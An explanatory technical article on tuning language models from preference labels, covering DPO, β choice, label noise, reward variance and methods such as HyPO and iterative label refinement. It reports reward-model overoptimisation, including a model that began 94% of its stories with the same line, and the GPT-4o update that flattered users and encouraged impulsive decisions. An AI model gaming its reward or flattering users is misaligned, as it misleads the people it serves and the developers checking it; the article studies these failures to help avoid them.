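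New labels didn't prevent overoptimisation entirely. In another run, a 4-billion-parameter model learned from a judge of the same size that wrote out its reasoning before choosing. The model's gold rating reached 803, then fell to 501 by step 460. An 8-billion-parameter model trained with the same kind of judge peaked earlier, at about step 130 rather than about step 320. Gao and colleagues had found that a larger model peaked at nearly the same KL divergence as a smaller one, but the two results may be compatible, since a larger model could reach that divergence in fewer steps.

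Raychev and colleagues also found that accuracy on a fixed set of labels was a poor guide to which judge would train the best model. Judges that wrote out their reasoning agreed with the gold judge more often on pairs of human-written stories, but in seven of eight comparisons, models trained by judges that gave only a verdict reached a higher peak. The team had also trained the two types of judge differently, so the reasoning may not be the cause. Within one judge's training run, a version with 79.2% accuracy produced a better model than a later version with 82.3%. A judge's noise rate on existing pairs can therefore fail to reflect the errors that matter once the model's answers change.

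The gold ratings call for some caution because part of the apparent improvement may be a closer match to the gold judge's preferences. One highly rated model began 94% of its stories with the same line. When a different judge compared the best models from the two types of training, it preferred those trained with verdict-only judges in 42 of 80 cases, which is close to chance.

### The GPT-4o update

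On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update that led GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, to flatter its users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI started withdrawing the update four days later.

OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes this and other changes weakened the influence of its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. In a shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

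The ratings carried some useful information. OpenAI says that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but that users' feedback can favour answers that agree with them. This is a bias, so more ratings wouldn't have removed it. Some of the thumbs-ups for flattering answers may not have been mistakes, since users may have liked those answers at the time, even if they didn't serve the users' longer-term interest.

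OpenAI's tests didn't stop the release because some of them had the same bias. Before the launch, the company gave the new model to a small group of users and looked at measures that included their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The results were good, as were those of most automated tests, but none of the automated tests measured flattery specifically. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway and later called that decision wrong.

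The case is good evidence that developers can miss a biased reward when they check the model against similar feedback. It is much weaker evidence about noise or tuning strength. OpenAI combined several changes, including new ways of using memory and fresher data, and said that each may have contributed. It didn't report a comparison with a version trained without the ratings, how much weight the ratings had, or how far the model moved. Either a gentler update or a differently weighted reward might have avoided the problem. The ratings also applied to single answers, so even their error rate wouldn't translate directly into a noise rate for preference pairs.

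## How weak tuning leaves a model unchanged despite good labels

Developers who worry about overoptimisation can raise β, lower the learning rate or stop training earlier. If they go too far, the result is under-optimisation, where the model finishes training without an improvement that the labels would support. In the two-answer example at β = 5, the model gives A only 57% of the time, although 80% of annotators prefer it.

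Under-optimisation is easy to miss because nothing gets worse. The tuned model's answers resemble the starting model's, and its win rate against the starting model stays near 50%. Two other situations look the same from outside:

- The starting model already behaves as annotators want. The labels may all be right, but they aren't informative.
- The labels carry no usable signal. Half of them may be random flips, or annotators with opposite tastes may cancel each other out.

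Stronger tuning helps only if the model is under-optimised. A model that already behaves well has little to gain from it, and if the labels are useless, stronger tuning mostly teaches the model the mistakes in individual labels.

### Telling the three cases apart

Developers can use best-of-n sampling to test the labels without training the language model. They train a reward model on the labels and use it to pick the best of four answers that the starting model gives to each prompt. A careful judge also picks the best of the same four. A second careful judge, who doesn't know how each answer was chosen, then compares each pick with a random answer from the starting model.

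| | Reward model's pick against a random answer | Careful judge's pick against a random answer |
|---|---|---|
| Under-optimisation | Better | Better |
| Model already behaves as annotators want | About equal | About equal |
| Labels carry no usable signal | About equal | Better |

If the answers the reward model picks from sets of four are clearly better than the starting model's usual answers, and the tuned model's answers aren't, training has stopped short of an available improvement. Picking from four answers involves so little optimisation (0.64 nats) that overoptimisation is unlikely to distort the result.

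The test can mislead in two ways. A reward model that is too small, or is trained on too few labels, will pick badly even if the labels are good. And if the starting model never gives a good answer to some kind of prompt, all four samples will be equally bad, so the model will look as if it has nothing left to learn. Developers can check for the second problem by asking the judges whether the answers are good.

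Tuning again on the same labels, with a lower β or more steps, gives more direct evidence. If an independent judge then prefers the new model, the earlier run was too weak. In some of Wu and colleagues' experiments, the win rate fell as β rose. Extrapolating the tuned model's weights further in the direction training moved them is a version of the same check that takes less compute.

### Why the loss can fall while the order stays the same

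The training loss is a poor substitute for these tests, because DPO can lower the loss on a pair without changing which answer the model is more likely to give. In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) calculate how far the loss has to fall before the more likely answer changes.

Suppose the starting model favours the rejected answer by c nats:

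$$c = \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)$$

The tuned model favours the chosen answer only once the margin m exceeds c. At the point where the order flips, m equals c, and the loss on the pair is

$$-\log\sigma(\beta c)$$

Every pair starts with a loss of 0.693. The table shows how low it has to go:

| Starting model favours the rejected answer by | β = 0.01 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.5 |
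|---|---|---|---|
| 5 nats | 0.668 | 0.474 | 0.079 |
| 20 nats | 0.598 | 0.127 | 0.00005 |
| 100 nats | 0.313 | 0.00005 | Practically 0 |

A gap of 20 nats isn't extreme. If both answers have 200 tokens, the rejected answer's tokens are about 10% more likely on average. Suppose β is 0.1 and the loss on such a pair has fallen to 0.2, which looks like good progress. Tuning has then closed about 15 of the 20 nats, so the rejected answer is still more than a hundred times as likely as the chosen one.

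The order flips when the margin m reaches 20 nats, whatever the value of β. By then, the factor σ(−βm) in the gradient has dropped from 0.5 to 0.12 if β is 0.1, and to 0.00005 if β is 0.5.

Sometimes even perfect training wouldn't make the model favour the chosen answer. Suppose 80% of many annotators prefer that answer, but the starting model favours the rejected one by about 20 nats. The labels support a shift of 1.39/β towards the chosen answer, which is 13.9 nats at β = 0.1, so the optimal model still favours the rejected answer by about 6 nats. More training steps only bring the model closer to that optimum, so reversing the order would require β below about 0.07. If the pair has only one label, enough training would reverse any order, but developers normally stop long before that.

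### How rarely DPO changes the order

Chen and colleagues define a model's ranking accuracy as the share of pairs on which it gives the chosen answer a higher probability than the rejected one. They measured it for a range of open models on samples of 1,000 pairs from each of six datasets. Most preference-tuned models scored below 60% on common datasets, where random guessing would score 50%.

Two of the models, Tulu 2 and Zephyr, have 7 billion parameters each and are available in versions from before and after DPO. These are their ranking accuracies when each answer's log-probability is divided by its length:

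| | AlpacaFarm | HH-RLHF (test set) | Synthetic Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 2 before DPO | 53.2% | 51.8% | 94.3% |
| Tulu 2 after DPO | 53.4% | 51.4% | 94.4% |
| Zephyr before DPO | 54.5% | 49.5% | 94.3% |
| Zephyr after DPO | 54.3% | 50.9% | 95.1% |

DPO hardly changed any of the ranking accuracy figures. On Synthetic Instruct, a set of machine-written answers, there was little room to improve because the starting models already ranked nearly every pair correctly. On HH-RLHF and on AlpacaFarm, where several people had labelled each pair, the models' accuracy was close to chance before tuning and remained so afterward.

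One possible explanation is that the developers had tuned these models on other data, so Chen and colleagues ran DPO themselves on HH-RLHF and measured ranking accuracy on the training pairs. They used GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B, with three random seeds for each. In the Pythia run they describe in detail, the loss fell steadily, but the margins grew mostly on pairs that the model had ranked correctly from the start. When the validation loss was lowest, the model had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs it had initially ranked wrongly. Ranking accuracy didn't improve much until the model was far into overfitting, so training for longer isn't a good fix.

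They also calculated how accurately the tuned models would rank the AlpacaFarm pairs after perfect training on the true preferences. For Tulu 2 and Zephyr, the median accuracy across five values of β was at least 97%. These figures probably overstate what the labels support, because each pair had only four annotators and the calculation treats a unanimous vote as a 99.9% preference. If 80% of people prefer an answer, four annotators will all choose it 41% of the time.

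The low accuracies also understate how much the models learned. Tuning can change a model's behaviour without changing the order of the two answers. A margin of 15 nats multiplies the chosen answer's probability relative to the rejected one's by over three million, even if the chosen answer remains the less likely of the two.

Length also distorts the comparison. One of the hardest pairs in Chen and colleagues' experiment comes from a conversation about VPN services, in which the user says they will look up some reviews. The chosen answer is a long paragraph of further advice, and the rejected answer is "You're welcome." The starting model gives the short reply a log-probability 458 nats higher, mainly because any particular long paragraph is improbable. A model could give excellent advice without assigning that paragraph a higher probability than "You're welcome." Dividing log-probability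 by length reduces the problem, but models don't generate answers from length-adjusted probabilities, so the adjusted ranking may not reflect what users see.

The experiment is therefore good evidence that ordinary DPO rarely reverses the starting model's order, but weaker evidence that the tuned models missed a real improvement. Establishing the second claim would require changing the order more often and checking whether the answers get better.

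### Premature satisfaction

Yuan and colleagues made a small change to DPO to address a problem they call premature satisfaction. In DPO, the training signal from a preference pair weakens once the model has improved on that pair relative to its starting point, even if it still favours the wrong answer.

In the example, β is 1 and the starting model favours the rejected answer by 3 nats, which makes it about 20 times as likely as the chosen one. Training has reduced the gap to 1 nat, so the rejected answer is still 2.7 times as likely. The margin is now 2, and the gradient weight σ(−2) is 0.119. The weight has therefore fallen by about three quarters from its initial 0.5, although the model still favours the rejected answer.

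A better reference model makes such pairs less common but doesn't eliminate them. Yuan and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters on the UltraFeedback training pairs. Even the strongest, which they had tuned with SimPO (a preference-tuning method that doesn't use a reference model), gave the rejected answer a higher probability on about 45% of pairs. They didn't adjust for length, so in some of these pairs the chosen answer may have had a lower probability only because it was longer.

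Their method, HyPO (Hybrid-DPO), changes one line of the loss. Let g be the tuned model's log-probability for the chosen answer minus its log-probability for the rejected one, and let g_ref be the same difference for the reference model. DPO's margin is g − g_ref. HyPO replaces it with

$$g - \max\{0,\; g_{\mathrm{ref}}\}$$

HyPO changes nothing when the reference model favours the chosen answer. If the reference model favours the rejected answer, HyPO treats it as neutral, so the training weight depends only on whether the tuned model ranks the two answers correctly. In the example, this raises the weight from 0.119 to 0.731.

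HyPO thus tunes more strongly than DPO on exactly the pairs that the starting model ranks wrongly. The earlier pair starts with the rejected answer 20 nats ahead. With β = 0.1 and many labels, 80% of which favour the chosen answer, DPO leaves the rejected answer about 6 nats ahead, whereas HyPO puts the chosen answer 13.9 nats ahead.

For a like-for-like test, Yuan and colleagues trained the same Llama 3 starting model on UltraFeedback for one epoch with identical settings. They also tried adding a term to DPO that raises the probability of the chosen answer directly. The win rates below are against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2, with GPT-4 as the judge:

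| Method | Held-out pairs ranked correctly | Win rate | Win rate adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 55.9% | 21.9% | 24.3% |
| DPO with the extra term | 56.3% | 21.9% | 26.1% |
| HyPO | 60.4% | 28.5% | 28.8% |

In a direct comparison, the judge preferred HyPO's answers to DPO's 55.9% of the time. The extra term achieved much less, even though Yuan and colleagues chose its strength by its AlpacaEval score. Standard DPO was therefore under-optimised at these settings, because the same labels supported an improvement that it missed. The paper's headline figure, an average relative improvement of 41.2% over DPO, is less useful here because the version that achieved it also uses a better reference model and requires an extra margin of 10 nats on every pair. In the Llama 3 ablations, clipping the reference accounts for roughly half of the gain over DPO.

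It's less clear that premature satisfaction explains the gain. The like-for-like runs used β = 0.01, where a pair's weight falls so slowly that it reaches 0.119 only at a margin of 200 nats, rather than 2. On a pair that starts 20 nats in the wrong order, DPO's weight is still 0.45 when the order flips. HyPO also gives wrongly ranked pairs more weight than DPO does from the first update, which may explain much of the improvement.

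### Accurate rewards that barely separate the model's answers

Reinforcement learning against a reward model can also leave a language model almost unchanged, even if the reward model ranks every pair correctly. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) traces this to low reward variance, meaning that the language model's likely answers all get similar scores.

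Suppose a language model gives answers A and B half the time each. One reward model scores them 1 and 0, and another scores them 0.51 and 0.49. Both rank A first, but reinforcement learning raises an answer's probability in proportion to how far its score exceeds the average, so the second reward model pushes the language model towards A 50 times more weakly. The second reward model might separate A and B widely from some third answer, but this hardly matters if the language model almost never gives that answer.

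A weak push at the start doesn't by itself prove that learning will be slow, since the push could grow quickly as the model changes. Razin and colleagues prove that it can't grow fast enough. If V is the reward variance under the starting model, averaged over the training prompts, the time needed to raise the average reward on a prompt by a fixed amount is at least

$$\text{constant} \times V^{-1/3}$$

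The bound applies to both the score used in training and the gold reward. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes the minimum time ten times as long. The proof assumes exact gradients and very small steps.

They also prove that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow, while training with an almost entirely inaccurate one is fast. The inaccurate one gives a high score to a single good answer and ranks almost everything else wrongly. Reinforcement learning quickly finds the good answer if the starting model gives it often enough. The proof covers a simplified model that adjusts each answer's probability separately.

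To see whether this matters in practice, the team tuned a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters on UltraFeedback prompts for six epochs. An existing reward model served as the gold reward and supplied every label, so there was no label noise. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of the starting model's own answers and the answers in UltraFeedback. They also built a perfectly accurate reward model with low variance by compressing the gold scores without changing their order. All the scores were on the same overall scale. Here are some of the reward models:

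| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the starting model's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the starting model's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained half on each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on UltraFeedback answers | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Gold reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| Compressed gold reward | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The compressed gold reward raised the true score much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. During the first couple of epochs, one of the imperfect reward models worked better than the gold reward. The gain in gold reward after one epoch had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, 0.94 with an average of variance and accuracy, and −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback answers. The negative correlation is weak evidence about reward models in general, because the comparison included so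 few of them and one was built specifically to be accurate and slow.

For developers with good labels, the table's row for UltraFeedback answers matters more than the top and bottom rows. The UltraFeedback labels were as correct as any others in the experiment, but they compared answers the language model was unlikely to give. The reward model trained on them separated the language model's own answers less clearly and ranked them less accurately. Labelling the starting model's own answers instead doubled the reward model's variance.

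High variance alone isn't enough. In another experiment, Razin and colleagues tuned several language models with four public reward models. The reward model with the highest variance produced the largest rise in its own score for every language model, but it was inaccurate, so the gold reward didn't rise to match. The best reward model depended on the language model.

A slow start doesn't mean a bad final result. In long runs with an imperfect reward model, the gold reward levelled off sooner and sometimes fell. Tuning with more accurate reward models usually reached a given gold reward with less KL divergence. Tuning with an accurate, low-variance reward model may therefore only need to run longer. Multiplying all the model's scores by a constant didn't change the results in the team's preliminary tests, and it also multiplies the random error in each update. Low variance doesn't affect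 best-of-n sampling, which uses only the order of the scores. This is another reason to try it when reinforcement learning seems to have no effect.

### Whether a good starting model should stay as it is

If the starting model is already good, developers may want only small changes. A label that contradicts a good model is more likely to be a mistake, and DPO limits the damage because its push towards the label fades. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that HyPO may amplify noise when the reference model is right and the label is wrong. HyPO pushes harder than DPO towards the wrong label on such a pair.

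Chen and colleagues' experiments also support this caution. They followed a Pythia model through one epoch of DPO, with GPT-4 judging 500 of its answers. Ranking accuracy and win rate rose together while the model was close to its starting point. Further away, ranking accuracy kept rising but the win rate fell, even though the loss on test data was still going down. The two measures diverged in a similar way when they reduced the reference model's influence in the loss, which let the model move further.

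HyPO also reduces the reference model's influence, yet it improved both measures. This may be compatible with Chen and colleagues' result, because HyPO ignores the reference model only on pairs that the reference model ranks wrongly, and Yuan and colleagues trained for a single epoch. Chen and colleagues weakened the reference model's influence on every pair and trained those models for up to five epochs.

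Yuan and colleagues' tests on an instruction-tuned Llama 3 model, which was good to begin with, give some support to both sides. These figures are for the full version of HyPO, with the better reference model and the additional margin:

| | Starting model | DPO | HyPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 win rate, adjusted for length | Not reported | 40.9% | 49.5% |
| TruthfulQA (avoiding common falsehoods) | 36.1% | 42.4% | 45.3% |
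| GSM8K (maths word problems) | 74.8% | 73.5% | 70.3% |
| Average of six tests, including these two | 61.6% | 63.3% | 62.8% |

Stronger tuning could still improve this model considerably, so the model's quality alone wasn't a reason to leave it unchanged. But the loss of 4.5 points in maths matters, and the win rate doesn't show it. Yuan and colleagues write that HyPO maintains or improves performance on all these tasks compared with the baselines, but their own maths results contradict this.

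The case for leaving a model alone is strongest when careful judges can't find better answers among its own samples. If they can, weak tuning misses an improvement, which developers have to weigh against any loss of abilities that the preference labels don't measure.

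## How the best strength depends on the labels and the starting model

The same amount of tuning can make one answer worse and barely correct another. Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, and treat the probability the model gives each one as the probability that it is the better answer. Tuning on a label shifts the log-odds between the two answers by the margin from the DPO loss.

In the first case, the starting model favours the better answer at 95%, which is log-odds of 2.94. An annotator who is right 80% of the time then marks the other answer as better. Taking that label into account should lower the log-odds by 1.39, to about 1.56, or 83% for the better answer. The model should therefore become less confident but still favour the better answer. If tuning lowers the log-odds by more than 2.94, the model will favour the worse answer.

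In the second case, the starting model gives the better answer only 20% of the time (log-odds of −1.39), and an annotator who is right 95% of the time labels the pair correctly. The label adds 2.94 to the log-odds, which again gives a combined probability of 83% for the better answer. If tuning shifts the log-odds by only 0.5, the model gives the better answer 29% of the time, so it still gives the worse one more often.

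| Shift towards the label | Better answer, starting at 95% with a wrong label | Better answer, starting at 20% with a right label |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 92% | 29% |
| 1.39 | 83% (supported by the evidence) | 50% |
| 2.94 | 50% | 83% (supported by the evidence) |
| 5 | 11% | 97% |

The two pairs need different shifts. The right shift depends only on how reliable the label is, but the starting model determines what happens if the shift is too large or too small.

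The same reasoning applies to a whole dataset. Suppose annotators label 100 pairs and get 80 right, and their mistakes are independent of the model's. If tuning is strong enough to copy every label, the model ends up with 80 pairs in the right order, wherever it started. A model that began with 60 right gains 20, and a model that began with 95 right loses 15. In the second case, the labels disagree with the starting model on 23 pairs and are wrong on 19 of them. This calculation is too pessimistic when mistakes are random, because a language model can learn the patterns the labels share and become more accurate than the labels.

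### Tuning as a Bayesian update

With two answers, the optimal model that Korbak, Perez and Buckley interpret as a Bayesian posterior in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* has a simple form:

$$\text{log-odds after} = \text{log-odds before} + \frac{r_A - r_B}{\beta}$$

Suppose the gap in reward equals the log-odds that one label supports, which is 1.39 for an annotator who is right 80% of the time. A penalty of β = 1 then gives exactly the Bayesian update. At β = 2, the label counts for half as much. At β = 0.1, it counts for ten times as much, as if ten such annotators had independently agreed, and the log-odds shift by 13.9. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) similarly describes a weak penalty as amounting to treating the evidence as absolute truth, and a strong one as making the update modest.

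A penalty can help even when the evidence is reliable. Korbak and colleagues argue that without one, a model tuned on a perfectly accurate reward still loses its variety and its ability to express uncertainty, which they call distribution collapse.

They also admit that the Bayesian view offers little guidance on choosing settings such as β. It shows what a given β implies about the quality of the evidence, but practitioners still have to find out how good the evidence is.

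Noisy labels seem to call for a higher β, and that is the usual practical advice. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends a β of 0.1 by default, 0.2 for noisy data or a model that already behaves nearly as wanted, and 0.01 only when the data are extremely clean and the model has to change a lot.

Yet in theory, noisier labels can also call for a lower β. Kruzhilov writes DPO's coefficient as β = λ/s, where λ is the penalty for moving away from the starting model and s measures how erratic the annotators are. If annotators become twice as erratic and the penalty stays the same, β should halve. Erratic labels make a real difference in quality look smaller than it is, and a lower β scales the difference back up.

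Kruzhilov's formula applies when there are enough labels for mistakes to average out, so that noise only makes the preference look weaker. The practical advice makes sense when there are few labels and the model can memorise individual mistakes.

### Whether a model's probabilities are beliefs

The shifts in the example are exact regardless of what the probabilities mean, because log-odds describe how often the model gives each answer. The claim that 83% is the right outcome is less certain because it assumes the probabilities are beliefs about quality, and there are several reasons to doubt that.

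A short, empty reply can have a high probability just because it is short, as in the VPN conversation. Two equally good wordings of the same answer also split the probability between them. A starting model may therefore give an answer 95% of the time out of habit, without strong evidence that the answer is better.

How sure someone is that an option is better also differs from how often they should choose it. A doctor who is 83% sure that one treatment is better should recommend it every time, instead of recommending the other to 17% of patients. Developers who want the best answer and don't need variety may want a lower β than Bayes' rule suggests, because a lower β makes the model give the answer that is probably best more often.

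Tuning can also make a model's probabilities less trustworthy. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) reports on a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters, tuned with DPO on 3,000 UltraFeedback pairs and tested on 22,267 questions. When β was lowered from 0.2 to 0.05, the calibration error (the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy) rose from 0.370 to 0.389, and the share of confident false answers rose from 7.2% to 7.6%. These changes are small, but the calibration error was large at every β tested, so a model that has already been preference-tuned may be a poor prior for the next round.

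Finally, adding log-odds assumes that the model and the annotator make independent mistakes. If both learned the same misconception, a label that agrees with the model adds very little evidence. The example is therefore a better guide to which way β should move than to what its value should be.

### Reliable and unreliable feedback on maths problems

Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025), in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision*, varied β and the quality of the labels together. Their starting model had deliberately learned from flawed examples. The main experiment used the GSM8K maths problems:

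1. They fine-tuned Gemma, a model with 2 billion parameters, on correct solutions to half of the training problems. It then wrote solutions to the other half, many of them wrong.
2. They fine-tuned a larger Mistral model, with 7 billion parameters, on Gemma's solutions. This starting model solved more problems than Gemma but far fewer than a Mistral model trained on correct solutions.
3. They trained another version of Gemma to judge which of two solutions was better.
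4. In each round of DPO, the Mistral model wrote six solutions to every problem. The team grouped these into three pairs and collected a label for each.

The labels came from an oracle with access to the right answers, from the Gemma judge, or half from each. The team tried values of β from 0.01 to 10 and compared accuracy after four rounds.

With the oracle's labels, a smaller β consistently gave better results. As the labels got worse, low values of β began to do harm. With labels from the Gemma judge alone, the model improved only within a narrow range of high β values, and the gains were limited.

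KL divergence from the starting model helps explain the difference. With oracle labels, the runs that moved further also gained more accuracy. This starting model had learned many mistakes from Gemma's solutions and needed a large change to correct them. With unreliable labels, a β low enough to allow that change led to overoptimisation, and a β high enough to prevent overoptimisation left most of the old mistakes in place. Adjusting β therefore can't fully solve the problem.

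The team also improved the unreliable labels by keeping only the 15% of comparisons about which the Gemma judge was most confident. After one round of DPO, accuracy was 36% with this selection and 32% with all the comparisons. Selecting the labels therefore made a bigger difference than three further rounds of DPO, over which accuracy fell from 35.9% to 34.1%.

*Learning from Saturated Data* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a model that judged its own answers. At β = 0.1, the tuned model solved 5.1% of problems on the first attempt. The best configuration, with β = 5, solved 13.6%, which was still worse than supervised fine-tuning. The paper suggests that noisy labels are the likely reason. The best configuration also used a particular learning rate and number of epochs, so β may not explain the whole difference.

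Ye and colleagues then tested people working under time pressure. Workers wrote 1,000 answers to everyday instructions, spending one to two minutes on each, and the team fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on them. Workers then had 30 to 60 seconds to compare each pair of the model's answers. Over two rounds, DPO with a high β improved the model slowly, while DPO with a low β improved it quickly at first and then stopped helping.

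The team suspects overoptimisation at low β, but also notes that the results most resembled those of its maths experiments with reliable comparisons. People could apparently still judge these answers fairly well in under a minute. The plateau may also be due to reused comparisons. The workers compared answers from models tuned at β = 0.1, and the team used those comparisons for every other β, so in the second round the other models learned from answers that weren't their own.

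### Using comparisons to repair the demonstrations

If the starting model learned its mistakes from bad demonstrations, developers can try to fix the demonstrations. Ye and colleagues call their method for doing this iterative label refinement, or ILR. Each round works as follows:

1. Split the demonstrations into two halves and fine-tune a separate model on each.
2. Have each model write new answers to the prompts in the half it didn't see, so that it can't repeat answers it memorised.
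3. Ask the annotator to compare each new answer with the existing demonstration.
4. Where the annotator prefers the new answer, replace the demonstration. In the maths experiments, the team replaced at most 15% of the data per round, starting with the comparisons about which the judge was most confident.
5. Fine-tune the original pretrained model again on the repaired data.

ILR did better than DPO in all four settings with model-written labels, which covered maths at two model sizes, database queries and safe instruction-following. It also did better in the study with human workers. These are the accuracies on GSM8K with the Gemma judge:

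| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 35.9% | 35.2% | 34.6% | 34.1% |
| DPO on comparisons between new solutions and the demonstrations | 36.3% | 36.2% | 35.4% | 34.8% |
| ILR | 36.5% | 37.4% | 38.5% | 37.9% |

In the middle row, DPO used the same kind of comparison as ILR. DPO's performance still declined, so ILR's advantage probably comes from how it uses the comparisons.

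After a single round, ILR had moved the model further from its starting point than DPO had, yet accuracy rose, so a large KL divergence isn't harmful in itself. Ye and colleagues attribute the gain to starting afresh each round, which keeps a model from inheriting its predecessor's errors. ILR may also help by limiting the influence of each mistake, though they don't test this. A wrong comparison puts at most one bad solution into a dataset of thousands, whereas a wrong label in DPO keeps pushing the margin in the wrong direction.

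The comparisons were necessary, because performance fell on every task when the team replaced demonstrations without asking for any judgement. An annotator who picks the better answer more than half the time doesn't always improve the data, although the team writes that this is enough. Suppose that out of 100 new answers, 20 would correct a bad demonstration and 30 would spoil a good one. An annotator who is right 55% of the time accepts, on average, 11 of the corrections and 13.5 of the worse answers, so the data get slightly worse. If the new answers are usually better than the old ones, even a poor annotator can help.

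ILR also takes more computation, since each round requires three fine-tuning runs. It applies only where there are demonstrations to repair. The comparison covers DPO but not reinforcement learning with a reward model.

### Pairs of similar and dissimilar answers

Wu and colleagues tested whether the best β depends on how much the two answers in a pair differ. They called the original pairs from about 170,000 HH-RLHF dialogues "low gap" because the two answers tend to be similar. To make a "high gap" dataset, they kept the chosen answers and replaced every rejected one with an answer from a fine-tuned 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. They then trained Pythia models of three sizes for one epoch and used GPT-4 to compare the models' answers with the dataset's chosen answers.

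When the 1.4-billion-parameter model was tuned on the low-gap pairs, raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 cut its win rate from 42% to 33%, but raising β improved the win rate with the high-gap pairs. Wu and colleagues conclude that low-gap pairs, whose two responses are similar, are informative and that the model should be tuned strongly on them, while a low β on high-gap pairs leads to overfitting.

The paper describes the high-gap data as lower in quality, but its labels are probably right more often, because few people would prefer the small Pythia model's answer to one an annotator had already chosen over another. HH-RLHF, the noisier of the two datasets, did best with the lowest β. The experiment therefore doesn't support a rule that noisy labels need a high β. It varies how similar the answers are and where the rejected ones come from, not the noise rate.

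Conflicting labels may explain the result, although Wu and colleagues don't test this. In HH-RLHF, annotators sometimes preferred the longer answer and sometimes the shorter one, and these conflicts limit how far any margin can grow. In the high-gap data, every label favours the dataset's style over the Pythia model's. Without conflicting labels to limit the margin, a low β lets training move the model far from the kind of text it normally writes.

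Their method, β-DPO, adjusts β during training. For each pair, let M be the margin multiplied by a baseline β₀, usually 0.1. The method sets β for each batch with

$$\beta_{\text{batch}} = \beta_0\,\big[1 + a\,(\bar M - M_0)\big]$$

Here M̄ is the average of M over the batch, M₀ is a running average over earlier batches, and a controls how strongly β responds to the difference between them. With a = 0.6, a batch whose M̄ is 0.5 above the running average gets β = 0.13, and a batch 0.5 below it gets β = 0.07.

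The method also drops 20% of each batch, mostly pairs with an M far from the running average. A very high M suggests that the model has little left to learn from the pair, and a very low one suggests a labelling error. On the original HH-RLHF data, the largest Pythia model won 51.5% of comparisons when trained with ordinary DPO, 55.2% with the adjustable β, 53.4% with the filter and 57.1% with both.

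Mixing the two datasets was a harder test:

| Share of high-gap pairs | Ordinary DPO | β set for each batch | β set for each pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50.2% | 57.7% | 49.2% |
| 40% | 29.2% | 34.9% | 16.8% |

Setting β for each batch helped at both levels, but it recovered only a small part of the performance lost to the extra high-gap pairs. Replacing some of the data would have recovered more.

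Wu and colleagues blame outliers for the failure of the pair-by-pair version. One way outliers could cause this is by making β negative, which trains the model towards the opposite of the label. With a = 0.6, their formula gives a negative β to any pair whose M is more than 1.67 below the running average, unless the code prevents it. Averaging over a batch makes such extreme values much rarer.

### When a higher β didn't help

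Gao, Alon and Metzler varied the noise rate directly. They fine-tuned T5-Large (770 million parameters) to summarise Reddit posts and to reply in helpful dialogues. The model generated eight answers to each prompt, and the team grouped them into four pairs. A gold reward model with 11 billion parameters defined the correct labels. The team then added one of three kinds of noise: random flips, the stochastic noise described earlier (which mostly affects pairs with close gold scores), or Gaussian noise. Gaussian noise imitates an inaccurate reward model by adding a normally distributed error to each gold score and labelling the answer with the higher total as the better one.

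The model was tuned with DPO at β = 0.5, and its win rate was measured as how often the gold reward model scored its answers above the starting model's. All three kinds of noise lowered the win rate by about the same amount at the same noise rate. Below 30% noise, another 10 percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. At 45% noise, the tuned model still won more than half of the comparisons.

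The steep fall in win rate as noise nears 50% is consistent with how random flips pull preferences toward an even split. At 40% noise, a preference keeps 20% of its original distance from an even split, and at 45% it keeps only 10%, so five more points of noise halve the signal. At 50% noise, the win rate dropped below one half. Labels that noisy contain no information, but training on a finite set of them still changes the model, and an arbitrary change to a fine-tuned model is more likely to hurt than help.

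The team then tried to limit the damage with stronger regularisation. Raising β generally didn't help, and on Reddit summaries with random or stochastic noise it sometimes lowered the win rate. Raising the dropout rate, which randomly switches off more of the network during training, made the results significantly worse.

Filtering the data worked better for some kinds of noise. The filter kept only pairs with a large enough gap between the two gold scores, expressed as the confidence that one answer is better. A threshold of 80% confidence, or a gap of 1.39, removed more than half of the pairs but still improved the results for stochastic and Gaussian noise at every noise rate, because those errors are most common on close pairs. It made no difference for random noise, which affects clear and close pairs equally. A threshold of 99% left too little data and made the results worse in every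 case.

This filter has an unrealistic advantage because it uses the gold reward, and developers with access to that reward could simply correct the labels. The experiments by Ye and colleagues are more encouraging because their filter used only the unreliable judge's confidence and still raised accuracy from 32% to 36%.

### Why the experiments seem to disagree

Ye and colleagues found that unreliable labels require a high β. Gao, Alon and Metzler found that raising β doesn't protect against noise. The two experiments differ in almost every other respect:

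| | Ye and colleagues | Gao, Alon and Metzler |
|---|---|---|
| Source of errors | A small model's misjudgements | Simulated noise |
| β | 0.01 to 10 | 0.5 by default, then higher |
| Model | Mistral, 7 billion parameters | T5-Large, 770 million parameters |
| Starting model's training | Flawed maths solutions | Human summaries and preferred replies |
| Labels | New ones in each of four rounds | One set |
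| Measure of quality | Correct answers | Win rate according to the gold reward |

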